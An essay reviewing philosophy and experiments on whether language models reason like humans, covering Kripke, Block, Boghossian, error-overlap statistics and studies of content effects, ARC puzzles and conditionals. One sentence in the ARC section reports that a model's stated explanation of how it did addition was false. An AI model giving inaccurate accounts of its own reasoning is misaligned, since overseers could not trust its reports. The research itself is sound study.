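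Kripke hinted at the argument in a footnote to his book on Wittgenstein and developed it in unpublished lectures. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012) describes it. The argument uses an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a machine has never handled a number as high as 57, everything it has done so far fits both operations. If it then answers 68 + 57 with 5, it has malfunctioned as an adding machine but worked perfectly as a "quadding" machine. The reverse is true if it answers 125. Testing it on larger numbers doesn't settle the question, because there is always some number it has not yet reached. Nor does it help to say that the machine would have answered 125 if it had not broken down, since this assumes that it was adding. We could ask the designer, but then the answer comes from the designer's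 intentions and not from the machine.

Several readers of Feser's post objected that an engineer could inspect the wiring. The reply is that real parts stick and melt, so no machine matches its ideal program perfectly, and a melted part is working correctly relative to a strange enough program. One reader mentioned an old Texas Instruments calculator that displays "Error" when a result is too large. It may be adding and failing at the limit, or it may be correctly performing a different operation that resembles addition up to the limit. *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, however, argues that the usual definition of when a machine computes a function can avoid Kripke's criticism without being circular.

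An error rate is always relative to a standard that someone has chosen. The choice is easy for a calculator, because designers and buyers agree that it should add. It is less obvious for a language model, because much of its training rewarded it for predicting text and no engineer specified addition. If the model continues "36 + 59 =" with 815, it has added incorrectly, but it may have correctly predicted what a child who forgets to carry would write. We normally take the user's request as the standard, which is sensible, but the resulting score measures how well the output serves the user and does not show what process produced it.

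Kripke's puzzle, first raised about people, is that nothing in someone's past sums seems to show that they meant plus and not quus. A natural answer is that they have a disposition to add, which tiredness or distraction sometimes masks, much as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject this answer because at least some of the interfering tendencies are fairly permanent and belong to the person. A small working memory, for example, is as much a part of someone as their tendency to add, so it is hard to say why it should count as mere interference with their real disposition.

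Teachers get round this in practice by giving the pupil a pencil and more time. A pupil who knows long multiplication will then make far fewer mistakes, while one who doesn't will still get the working wrong. This doesn't answer Kripke, because the teacher assumes that the pupil is trying to multiply. But it does separate two explanations of the same low score, and researchers can do the same with a model by removing a suspected obstacle and seeing which errors disappear.

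### A machine that looks up every answer

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, argues that a machine could respond sensibly to anything without being intelligent. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. In Block's example, a team of programmers picks out all the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party talks sense, and stores them in the machine. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would always give a sensible reply, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every witty remark it makes.

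Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we stop admiring him once we learn his method. Block's argument rules out this kind of process, but it does not require intelligence to work as it does in humans. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism".

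Critics have objected that the machine could not exist. By Block's rough figures, an hour's conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. An opponent might add that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without needing such vast resources. Block replies that this concedes his point, since it sets a condition on the system's internal processes. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's use of language, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

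A language model is not this machine. GPT-3's 175 billion weights could not hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way. The size objection therefore matters more as evidence about real systems than it does in Block's argument about concepts. A system that gives sensible answers to a very wide range of new questions can't be using a complete table, though it may still be using some other shortcut. For a narrow task, a complete table is practical. The 8.1 billion products of five-digit numbers would fit on a laptop, and a program that looked them up would score 100% without any method of multiplication. If MathGLM had scored 100% on five-digit products, that alone would not have shown that it had the algorithm Marcus was looking for.

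Block also considers the distinction between competence and performance. On Chomsky's view, people can understand sentences of any length if we ignore boredom, forgetfulness and death. An objector says that such idealised people could also keep up a sensible conversation for ever, whereas the lookup table would run out. Block agrees, but replies that we need a theory of the internal mechanisms to say which limits we are ignoring, because we have to distinguish memory from language processing and both from motivation. Likewise, the claim that a model can multiply and that its errors are only slips is about its internal process, and a score alone cannot establish it.

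### Taking premises to support a conclusion

Ruling out lookup tables leaves open what a process needs to count as reasoning. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) starts with someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. For this to be inference, the first two thoughts must do more than cause the third. A habitually depressed man may find that whenever he thinks he is having fun, he goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly and reliably, but he does not infer the second from the first.

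According to Boghossian, the man isn't reasoning because he doesn't take his fun to be any reason to believe in the suffering. Boghossian's Taking Condition requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of this. The condition also explains why leaping straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem hardly seems to be an inference. The theorem follows from more basic truths of mathematics, so a person who made this leap would never go from truth to falsehood. But without the long proof in between, an ordinary person can't see that the axioms support the theorem. A step can therefore be perfectly reliable without being reasoning, even when a person takes it.

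Boghossian himself raises two objections to the condition. The first is a regress that goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". If this belief works as an extra premise, the reasoner must also take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, which adds another belief, and so on. The second objection is that the condition is too demanding for ordinary thinkers. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, thinks his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree, and looks behind the hedge instead. He seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of one statement supporting another.

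McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, think these objections justify giving up the condition. They add that a belief about support would itself have to be rational. A detective would seemingly have to infer that the fingerprints on the weapon support the butler's guilt, which starts another regress. McHugh and Way keep a weaker requirement, that reasoners *treat* their premises as if they supported the conclusion, whether or not they think about support. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects the stronger condition, arguing that it can't plausibly explain everything we know by inference and that we can understand inference without it.

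Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, defends the condition that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. He says that in basic cases this taking comes from intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so it needs no earlier inference. He argues that it also needs no further inference to have its effect. A tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and a forehand if it comes to the right, acts on this general intention without working out each stroke. On his account, taking is tacit in children and in adults in a hurry, like the rules a practised user follows when unlocking a phone while thinking about something else.

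Boghossian also excludes calculators and computers from the kind of inference that interests him. This kind of inference gives thinkers a basis for their beliefs, allows others to judge that basis as good or bad, and makes the thinkers responsible for having reasoned well or badly. We don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. At most, we hold the people who design, build or use them responsible. Requiring responsibility would exclude every current language model, however well it performed, and Boghossian thinks it probably excludes animals too. But he says that it is up to us which notion of inference we are interested in. Experiments on models can't confirm or refute that choice.

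McHugh and Way's weaker requirement is easier to connect with experiments, although they wrote it for thinkers, not machines. Something that treats a premise as support for a conclusion should give up the conclusion when that premise is withdrawn. In the earlier example, a system that still says Dana is not on the night crew after being told that she has no key was not relying on the key. Even a calculator responds to its inputs in this limited way, since its answer changes from 95 to 94 when we change 59 to 58. A convincing test would have to cover many kinds of premise in many subjects, including irrelevant premises that should make no difference. We would also need to know *which* changes misled the system, which we can't learn from an overall error rate.

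### What shared mistakes can reveal

Sometimes a mistake is the best evidence that someone has learned a rule. Many small children say "went" correctly and then, some months later, begin to say "goed", so they make more errors than before. Adults don't say "goed", so the children probably didn't copy it. Most likely, they have learned to add "-ed". Marcus recalls that he and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in the early 1990s that children learn regular verbs by an abstract rule and irregular ones by similarity. If that is right, the same person uses both methods, and the pattern of their errors helps to distinguish the two, even when the number of errors would be misleading.

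When we compare two reasoners, we can ask whether they fail on the same items. Some overlap is bound to occur by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a measure called Cohen's kappa to allow for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both reasoners get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are *p* and *q*, and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Kappa is 0 if observed agreement equals expected agreement, 1 if both reasoners succeed and fail on exactly the same items, and negative if observed agreement is lower than expected.

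Suppose that Ann and Ben each get 80 of 100 problems right, and that they agree on 80 of the 100. By chance we would expect both to be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the items and both to be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement. So

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

| | Ben right | Ben wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ann right | 70 (64 by chance) | 10 (16 by chance) |
| Ann wrong | 10 (16 by chance) | 10 (4 by chance) |

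The two agree on 80% of the problems, mostly because both are good at the task. Their shared mistakes are more informative, since they have ten in common and chance alone would produce four.

Kappa can measure error overlap only when both reasoners make mistakes. If one is always right, observed and expected agreement are equal and kappa is 0, so a calculator within its range has no measurable error overlap with anyone, whatever method it uses. Unequal accuracy also limits kappa. If one reasoner gets 95% right and another 80%, kappa can't exceed about 0.35, even if every mistake of the better one is also a mistake of the worse one. As models improve, researchers therefore need harder problems on which both reasoners still make errors.

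The measure also counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. If Ann and Ben both answer 85 to 36 + 59, they probably both forgot to carry the 1. If Ben answers 23 instead, he probably subtracted. Even high overlap doesn't prove that two reasoners use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that put lists in order by different steps but always produce the same output.

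They also say that zero overlap in errors means two reasoners are not using the same strategy, which is true only if the errors are systematic. Two people may both use the carry method but lose concentration at random moments. On problems of equal length, their errors would then overlap no more than chance predicts.

For this reason, researchers have to measure how far people agree with one another before they interpret a model's kappa. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on pictures that gave one object the texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068, about a fifth as high, between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. Two people presumably see in much the same way, but they fall well short of a perfect kappa of 1 because each has lapses and makes guesses that the other doesn't share. If people had agreed with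 each other only at the level of chance, we could have learned nothing from the network's low score.

Agreement between people is a practical ceiling, not a mathematical one. A model that captured what most people find difficult, without any one person's lapses, might agree with each of them slightly more than they agree with each other. Agreement between pairs of networks was well above the human figure. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network built to imitate the primate visual system, reached 0.711, while CORnet-S reached only 0.066 with people. If the ceiling comes from individuals, researchers should compare the model with individuals, as Geirhos and colleagues did. A group's majority answer has fewer random errors, so a score against the majority measures something different from a score between two people.

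### Equal conditions

A low overlap may come from the way researchers ran the test. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that a difference in scores may reflect constraints on how people and machines can show their abilities, rather than the abilities themselves. He recommended putting human limits on machines, machine limits on people, or adapting the task to each. For example, an image network has to choose one of its labels, so it may label a pattern that looks like static as some kind of animal, while a person is free to say that it looks like static. When experimenters asked people to guess which label a machine had given such a picture, people chose correctly more often than chance would predict.

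Comparing people and models on sums raises the same difficulty. It is unfair to compare a model that must answer at once with a person who has a pencil, or a model that can run a program with a person who has no aids. Both need the same items, comparable instructions and examples, and the same permission to write things down. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and limited both people's and networks' answers to the same 16 categories.

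However, conditions can't be equal in every respect. Some models read digits in groups of three, and people don't. If spacing the digits out removes a model's errors, its trouble was with reading the problem rather than multiplying, just as a pupil who gets sums wrong may only need glasses. If all the errors remain, the grouping of digits doesn't explain them. Experimenters still have to decide which features of a system are obstacles and which belong to the ability they are testing, and Handfield and Bird found that decision very hard to justify for people.

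### Four rival accounts

Four accounts of how models and people reason could each be consistent with a high score. In the first, both use a *shared abstract procedure*. They work out the structure of a problem, apply the same kinds of steps, and sometimes make mistakes. In the second, both use *pattern matching*, so people too mostly answer based on how a problem, including its content, resembles past cases. Under either account, models would reason much as people do.

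Kambhampati applies the term *approximate retrieval* only to models. He told Quanta Magazine that a model needs to absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to put together a plausible result, which something else can then check, without having to learn a general reasoning process. He thinks this explains why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. He also expects an "inference horizon", a limit on how far training enables a model to follow steps, which newer models have extended without necessarily learning the algorithm.

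The fourth account is *real reasoning by a different route*. Block's Martians show that this is at least coherent, and Masley holds a version of it. He does not claim that models can do all the thinking people do, but he points out that being unable to think as Einstein could doesn't mean that he can't think. In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, which supports the claim that the route is different, though she is much more doubtful that models reason.

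The accounts are too loose for strict deductions, so the table gives what each would lead us to expect. Effort means the time people take and the amount of text a model writes.

| | Shared abstract procedure | Pattern matching in both | Approximate retrieval | Real reasoning by a different route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content effects | Small in both | Large in both, on similar topics | Large in models, following what is common in training text | Any size, and not necessarily like people's |
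| Error overlap | Above chance where some steps are harder for both | Close to the level between people | Above chance where the text contains human errors, otherwise low | Low, apart from items that are hard by any method |
| Effort | Rises with the number of steps | Rises with unfamiliarity | Follows the length of similar solutions in training | Rises with what is hard for the model |
| Longer problems | Gradual decline as slips add up | Decline as problems become less familiar | Sharp drop beyond the lengths covered in training | Depends on the route |
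| Repeated runs | Failures move from item to item | The same unfamiliar items keep failing | The same items keep failing until someone rewords them | No firm prediction |

Several of these predictions separate the accounts less well than people assume. The first three accounts all predict that accuracy will fall on longer problems, which critics often cite, so only the shape of the decline can help tell them apart. If a model gets 85% of 25-step problems right and its slips are independent, it should get about 66% of 64-step problems right. A score of 5% would need another explanation. The model may have reached the end of a memorised pattern, or a limit on how much it is allowed to write.

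Effort that rises with difficulty doesn't show reasoning either, because hard problems usually have more steps and are also less familiar. Researchers would have to separate these two factors, for instance by comparing a long but routine calculation with a short, unusual puzzle. Content effects, in which a problem's subject matter affects accuracy, are evidence against a purely abstract procedure. But they are equally consistent with pattern matching in both models and people and with approximate retrieval. The predictions of these two explanations differ only where models and people have had different experience, as with a subject that is common online but rarely comes up in daily life.

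Error overlap above chance is compatible with all four accounts, since a problem with more steps gives any reasoner more opportunities to fail. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing items with the same number of steps, but a model trained on human writing may still have learned human mistakes from the text without sharing the process that led to them. Differences between repeated runs are also weak evidence, because the software that picks each token usually does so partly at random. It is more useful to know whether the failures occur on different items each time, as slips do, or on the same ones. But a person with a mistaken rule also fails on the same items every time, so persistent failure doesn't by itself point to retrieval.

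The fourth account is the hardest to test because it fits almost any result until someone specifies the different route. Once someone does, the account can yield more precise predictions than any of the others. For example, the two-path account of 36 + 59 correctly implied which digit would change when researchers suppressed the features for a final 6.

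## Do language models make the mistakes that people make?

Psychologists have spent decades recording the errors people make in reasoning. Many are content effects, which come from a problem's subject matter rather than its logic. A model that ignored content would reason differently from people, and perhaps better.

### Cards and syllogisms

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show D, F, 3 and 7. To check that every D has a 3 on its back, someone must turn over the D and the 7, since only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Most people choose the D, but they add the 3 much more often than the 7. Turning over the 3 is pointless because other letters may also have a 3 behind them. Very few of Wason's participants got the whole answer right, even after he had warned them about this mistake.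 In later research, mathematics students and academic mathematicians scored below 50%.

People do much better on a version with the same logic in which the cards stand for customers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Shown "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", far more of them choose the beer and the 16. However, some studies found poor scores even with rules that seemed quite natural.

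Beliefs also interfere with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. All students are readers, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. Many people accept this argument, but it is invalid, since the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If "write essays" becomes "are professors", the conclusion sounds wrong and people are much more likely to reject the argument. In an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

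Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems of both kinds and gave them to people and to large models from 2022 and 2023, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They also set an easier task, with questions such as whether seas would be bigger or smaller than puddles if puddles were bigger than seas. People and models usually got the easier questions right, whatever the content. On the syllogisms, people and every model were more accurate when logic and belief pointed to the same answer, and the models tended to get the same syllogisms wrong as people did.

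On the card task, participants had to choose exactly two cards, so a guess would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. The models also did better on realistic rules, although for two models the advantage was not quite statistically significant.

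The larger models generally scored higher than people on the cards, and they made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, here the D and the 3. Models did this less often than people, but they were more likely to turn over a card like the F, to which the rule doesn't apply. These differences are less certain than the content effects, because scoring the models' answers another way made some of their errors look more human. When the researchers prompted a strong model to write out its steps, it was fairly accurate even on arbitrary rules.

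Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the shared effects. A model trained on human writing may copy the bad inferences in it. Or models and people may both rely on belief because it usually works, since most conclusions they encounter are believable. Only the second explanation would mean that models and people make the same mistake for the same reason, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between the explanations.

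### Everyday cause and effect

Because few people ever need to test a rule about cards, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) used everyday scenes in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. For example, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader chooses whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around only changes what Ali is facing. The 433 problems covered 11 categories. Some asked for the outcome and others for the cause, and all had two possible answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

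The researchers tested 142 people online in January 2025 and 46 models, ranging from the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 XL of 2019 to GPT-5.2 of late 2025. People's average accuracy was 0.71. The model that best matched people's results was gemma-4-12b, a 2026 Google model with 12 billion weights, although its accuracy was only 0.61. Its average results for each category and type of question had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Both were less accurate on compass directions with nearby objects such as paintings, where people scored 0.58, than with distant cities, where they scored 0.64. Both did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. The match was weaker for individual problems within a category, but it held across many models, and word frequency didn't explain it.

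Changing one noun could greatly change people's answers. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when it was stew instead of coffee.

Surely more than 1% of adults know that stew on a table cools down. Participants may have sensibly guessed from the mention of the stove that Ali was about to heat the stew, since people heat stew on a stove more often than they heat coffee on one. If so, "warmer" is a reasonable answer to a slightly different question, and the human score of 0.71 partly measures how people fill in missing details. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked for the more likely answer.

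The researchers ruled out carelessness as the main cause of participants' errors by testing a second group and repeating some of the problems later in the session. Participants who got a problem wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, by a factor of 3.84, and some even defended their wrong answers in writing. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.60. The paper gives the size of the group as 70 in some places and 49 in another, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that difference.

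The strongest models did better than people. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from January 2025, scored 0.90 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. But their results predicted human accuracy less well than some weaker models' results did, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Still, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on the problems that more people got wrong, even after the researchers allowed for the category and type of question, so those problems may have been harder for the model too, even when it solved them.

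### From the model's mechanism to the human one

Critics often cite content effects as evidence that models only match patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan accept the point about models and extend it to people. In their view both mostly rely on pattern matching for everyday reasoning, and models resemble people because of it. They looked for evidence inside the models, in the attention heads, which are components of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. (The paper also calls them neurons, but a head is a larger unit.)

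They started with a problem such as the one about the painting and altered it in two ways. Replacing "north" with "south" changes the right answer, while replacing the painting with a mountain doesn't. For each head, they ran the model on the original problem but inserted the head's output from the altered one. They classed the head as content-sensitive if the painting-to-mountain change had more effect on the model's preference between the two answers, and as sensitive to the abstract relation if the north-to-south change had more effect. The models had heads of both kinds.

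In gemma-4-12b, switching off even a few of the most content-sensitive attention heads made the model's results match people's much less closely. Switching off the most abstract heads reduced the match less than switching off heads at random. The pattern was the same on average across the 15 models that best matched people.

This is good evidence about how these models come to resemble people, but much weaker evidence about people. People's accuracy varied with content, and a head that responds identically to coffee and stew can't help a model reproduce the difference in accuracy between them. We should therefore expect content-sensitive heads to do well on this measure whether or not people use anything like them. The result was not inevitable, though, because the problems also differed in the relations they tested, and the abstract heads might have mattered more for those.

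The models also learned from text that people wrote, and Lampinen and colleagues think they could have copied human errors from it. If so, the heads show how a model reproduces people's answers, not how people arrived at them. The content-sensitive heads do more than produce mistakes, because switching them off also made the models less accurate. Nobody inspected the inside of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2, so the account covers only models that do about as well as people or worse. Studdiford and Lupyan say they can't tell whether the stronger ones use abstract models of the world.

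Their reply to the critics doesn't depend on any of this. If being misled by irrelevant content proved that something doesn't reason, their human participants wouldn't reason either. To argue that models don't reason, critics will have to find a different kind of error or show that models make this kind where people don't.

### Wrong answers to grid puzzles

Puzzles with many possible wrong answers reveal more about how someone went wrong than a yes-or-no question, such as whether soup gets warmer. The best-known puzzles of this sort come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, cell by cell.

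In one puzzle, every "before" grid contains several shapes, all alike except for one. In the "after" grid, the odd one out is red and the others are blue. Many people mistakenly colour the rightmost shape red. This works for the first two examples, where the odd shape happens to be on the right, but not for the third.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct such mistakes as short computer programs. They had answers from more than 1,700 people and a correct program for nearly every puzzle. They discarded wrong answers that looked like stray clicks, such as grids with only one or two wrong cells. For each remaining wrong answer, they asked a language model to change a few lines of the correct program, ran the changed program, and kept it only if it produced the same wrong grid. For the puzzle with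 the odd shape, one such change replaces "least common" with "rightmost".

This method reproduced 49% of people's wrong answers and 52% of those from Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model with 27 billion weights. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025 with about 120 billion weights, it reproduced between 54% and 63% across three levels of reasoning effort. So roughly half of the mistakes by people and models fit rules close to the right one. The rest may have come from more elaborate rules, or from no coherent rule at all.

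The reconstructed programs suggest that people and models both oversimplify. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method tends to shorten programs, but only by 5% when it was used to reproduce correct answers. Models showed the same tendency to oversimplify, most strongly when they were least accurate. After correcting for the method's own effect, the shortening was 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 29% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. However, the method could only replace lines, not add them, so it was bound to miss many errors that made the rule more complicated.

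About 23% of the human errors the method captured came from rules that fitted at least one example, like the rule about the rightmost shape. Rules that fitted only some examples more often fitted the first ones on the screen than the last. LeGris and colleagues think people may check rules in order and stop when one seems good enough, though they note puzzle designers may also tend to put the simplest examples first. Only one of the four model set-ups, GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, showed the same bias towards early examples. For both people and models, the most common error was picking the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity.

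The researchers trained three classifiers to tell from the reconstructed program whether a person or a model had made the mistake, using counts of the operations that each program had gained or lost. Given one human and one machine error on the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models inserted arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in 10% to 16% of their errors, compared with about 5% for people. People more often left out a step that fills in or recolours cells.

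The classifiers relied on crude counts, so a better one might find clearer differences. The same study has more direct evidence of a difference, because puzzles that were hard for people were only slightly more likely to be hard for a model (correlations of 0.30 to 0.34). The models were much more alike in which puzzles were hard for them. People and models therefore seem to make similar kinds of mistake, but largely on different puzzles.

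### Right answers from unintended rules

A reasoner can also get the right grid by using a rule that the puzzle's designer did not intend. Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute looked for this in ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked for the rule in words as well as the grid, then classified the rules by hand. They tested three 2025 reasoning models of undisclosed size (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) and compared them with people who had taken part in an earlier study.

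In one puzzle, the answer is the middle colour in a line, and a typical person described the rule that way. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest. The code numbers are arbitrary labels, needed because the models received the grids as text. Both rules give 5 if the colours are 2, 5 and 8 in that order, but if the order is 5, 2 and 8, the middle colour is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer on the test grid.

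With text input and permission to run Python code, o3 got 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about the same share of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often, while people wrote more about shapes and objects. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did addition was false. In this study, though, the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

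The comparison was unequal because people saw the puzzles as pictures, with no code numbers to sort. Nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they solved the puzzles as text. The team also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap may well be smaller than 20 points.

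When the models received pictures as well, their accuracy fell sharply. Even with Python, o3 got only 29% of the grids right. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it sometimes found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid. Judging o3 by its grids alone would overstate its ability to find the intended rules with text and understate it with pictures.

Testing a rule on more grids can show whether it works only by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this kind, and gave each puzzle ten test grids. They tested open models from 2025 and 2026 with between 8 and about 120 billion weights. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but even it got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If it had had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have got all ten right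 on only about 1% of the puzzles, so it had evidently found a dependable rule for some of them. On the others it got a little over half the grids right on average, which could mean that its rules worked only in some cases or that it applied correct rules badly. The paper gives no human scores for these puzzles, so we don't know how much more consistent people would be.

### Where people and models go different ways

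In a classic problem that catches hasty thinkers, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, a summary that a research team posted on a Springer Nature website, describes how OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 handled new versions of such problems. The oldest models couldn't give sensible answers, those in the middle gave intuitive wrong answers much as people do, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided those mistakes and did better than people. Only a few of the dozen or so models came close to people's mix of right and intuitive answers, and the hardest questions for people were not always the hardest for models.

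Models and people also responded differently to advice on how to approach the problem. Telling the intermediate models to think step by step made them more accurate, and a single worked example helped them a great deal. All these models are several generations old, and even the same product could change. When the team retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, some of the results were worse.

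More recent models differ from people in how they understand the word "if". Suppose Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and Paul doesn't mow it. Most people say that he didn't get the money, although strictly speaking he could have earned it in some other way. If Mary instead says that there is pizza in the oven if John is hungry, and John isn't hungry, many people say that there is still pizza, because his hunger doesn't affect what is in the oven. Both answers, though opposite, go beyond the literal meaning of what Mary said.

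*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 people and 25 models on such questions in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. People gave the expected answer over 88% of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn and 57% for sentences like the one about the pizza. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 from 2025, took the sentences literally, so they rarely gave the expected answer to either kind. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if". One of these, Meta's Llama 3.3 from 2024, with 70 billion weights, gave the expected answer 97% of the time for sentences like the lawn one and 17% for those like the pizza one. Results varied little between languages.

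The paper calls the expected answers "accurate", but by strict logic GPT-5 was right, since Mary's words leave both questions open. A model can therefore score lower here for being too logical. The wording may have encouraged literal answers, because each question began by asking what was true based on what Mary said. But people read the same words and still drew on what they knew about lawns, money and ovens. They may have done the same with the stew on the table, where the strongest models were again more literal and less like people.

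Some differences between models and people do not come from the model being too logical. In *Semantic Deception* (2025), de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues replaced the digits and signs in a sum with words. In one example, 34,825 + 6,071 became a request to name the capital of France in one word. The prompt explained the code and asked for the calculation, so the right answer was 40,896, not "Paris". The researchers tested five such sums ten times each, with codes that ranged from meaningless strings of letters to real questions.

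| Model | Correct sums, code of meaningless letters | Correct sums, code that reads as a question with a one-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 94% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 96% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 100% | 88% |
| o1 (2024) | 100% | 94% |

GPT-4o always tried to do the sum, but the meaning of the words still caused errors in its arithmetic. All four models are large, and of the two reasoning models, o1 did best and DeepSeek-R1 did worst. de Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models don't genuinely reason, which is hard to reconcile with o1's results. o1 made no mistakes at the easier levels, and at the hardest level it answered the question instead of doing the sum 6% of the time. The study also had no human participants. People are slower to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of another colour, so the meaning of the words would probably interfere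 with their performance here too. Few of them would write "Paris" after reading the instructions, but they might well make mistakes in decoding.

Analogy problems let us compare models directly with people. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. If e and m swap places in the alphabet, so that m follows d and e follows l, then a b c d becomes a b c m, and i j k l should become i j k e. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave 263 people and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, problems with ordinary and altered alphabets, including some alphabets made of symbols. When the alphabet was altered, people remained accurate on the simple problems, but all three models became much worse. People and models both did badly on complicated problems, even with the ordinary alphabet.

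*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offers a good reply to an earlier version of this result. It argues that the altered problems mainly tested counting along an unfamiliar alphabet. When GPT-4 could run code to count positions, it solved them about as well as people. Difficulty with counting may therefore have hidden an ability to see the analogy.

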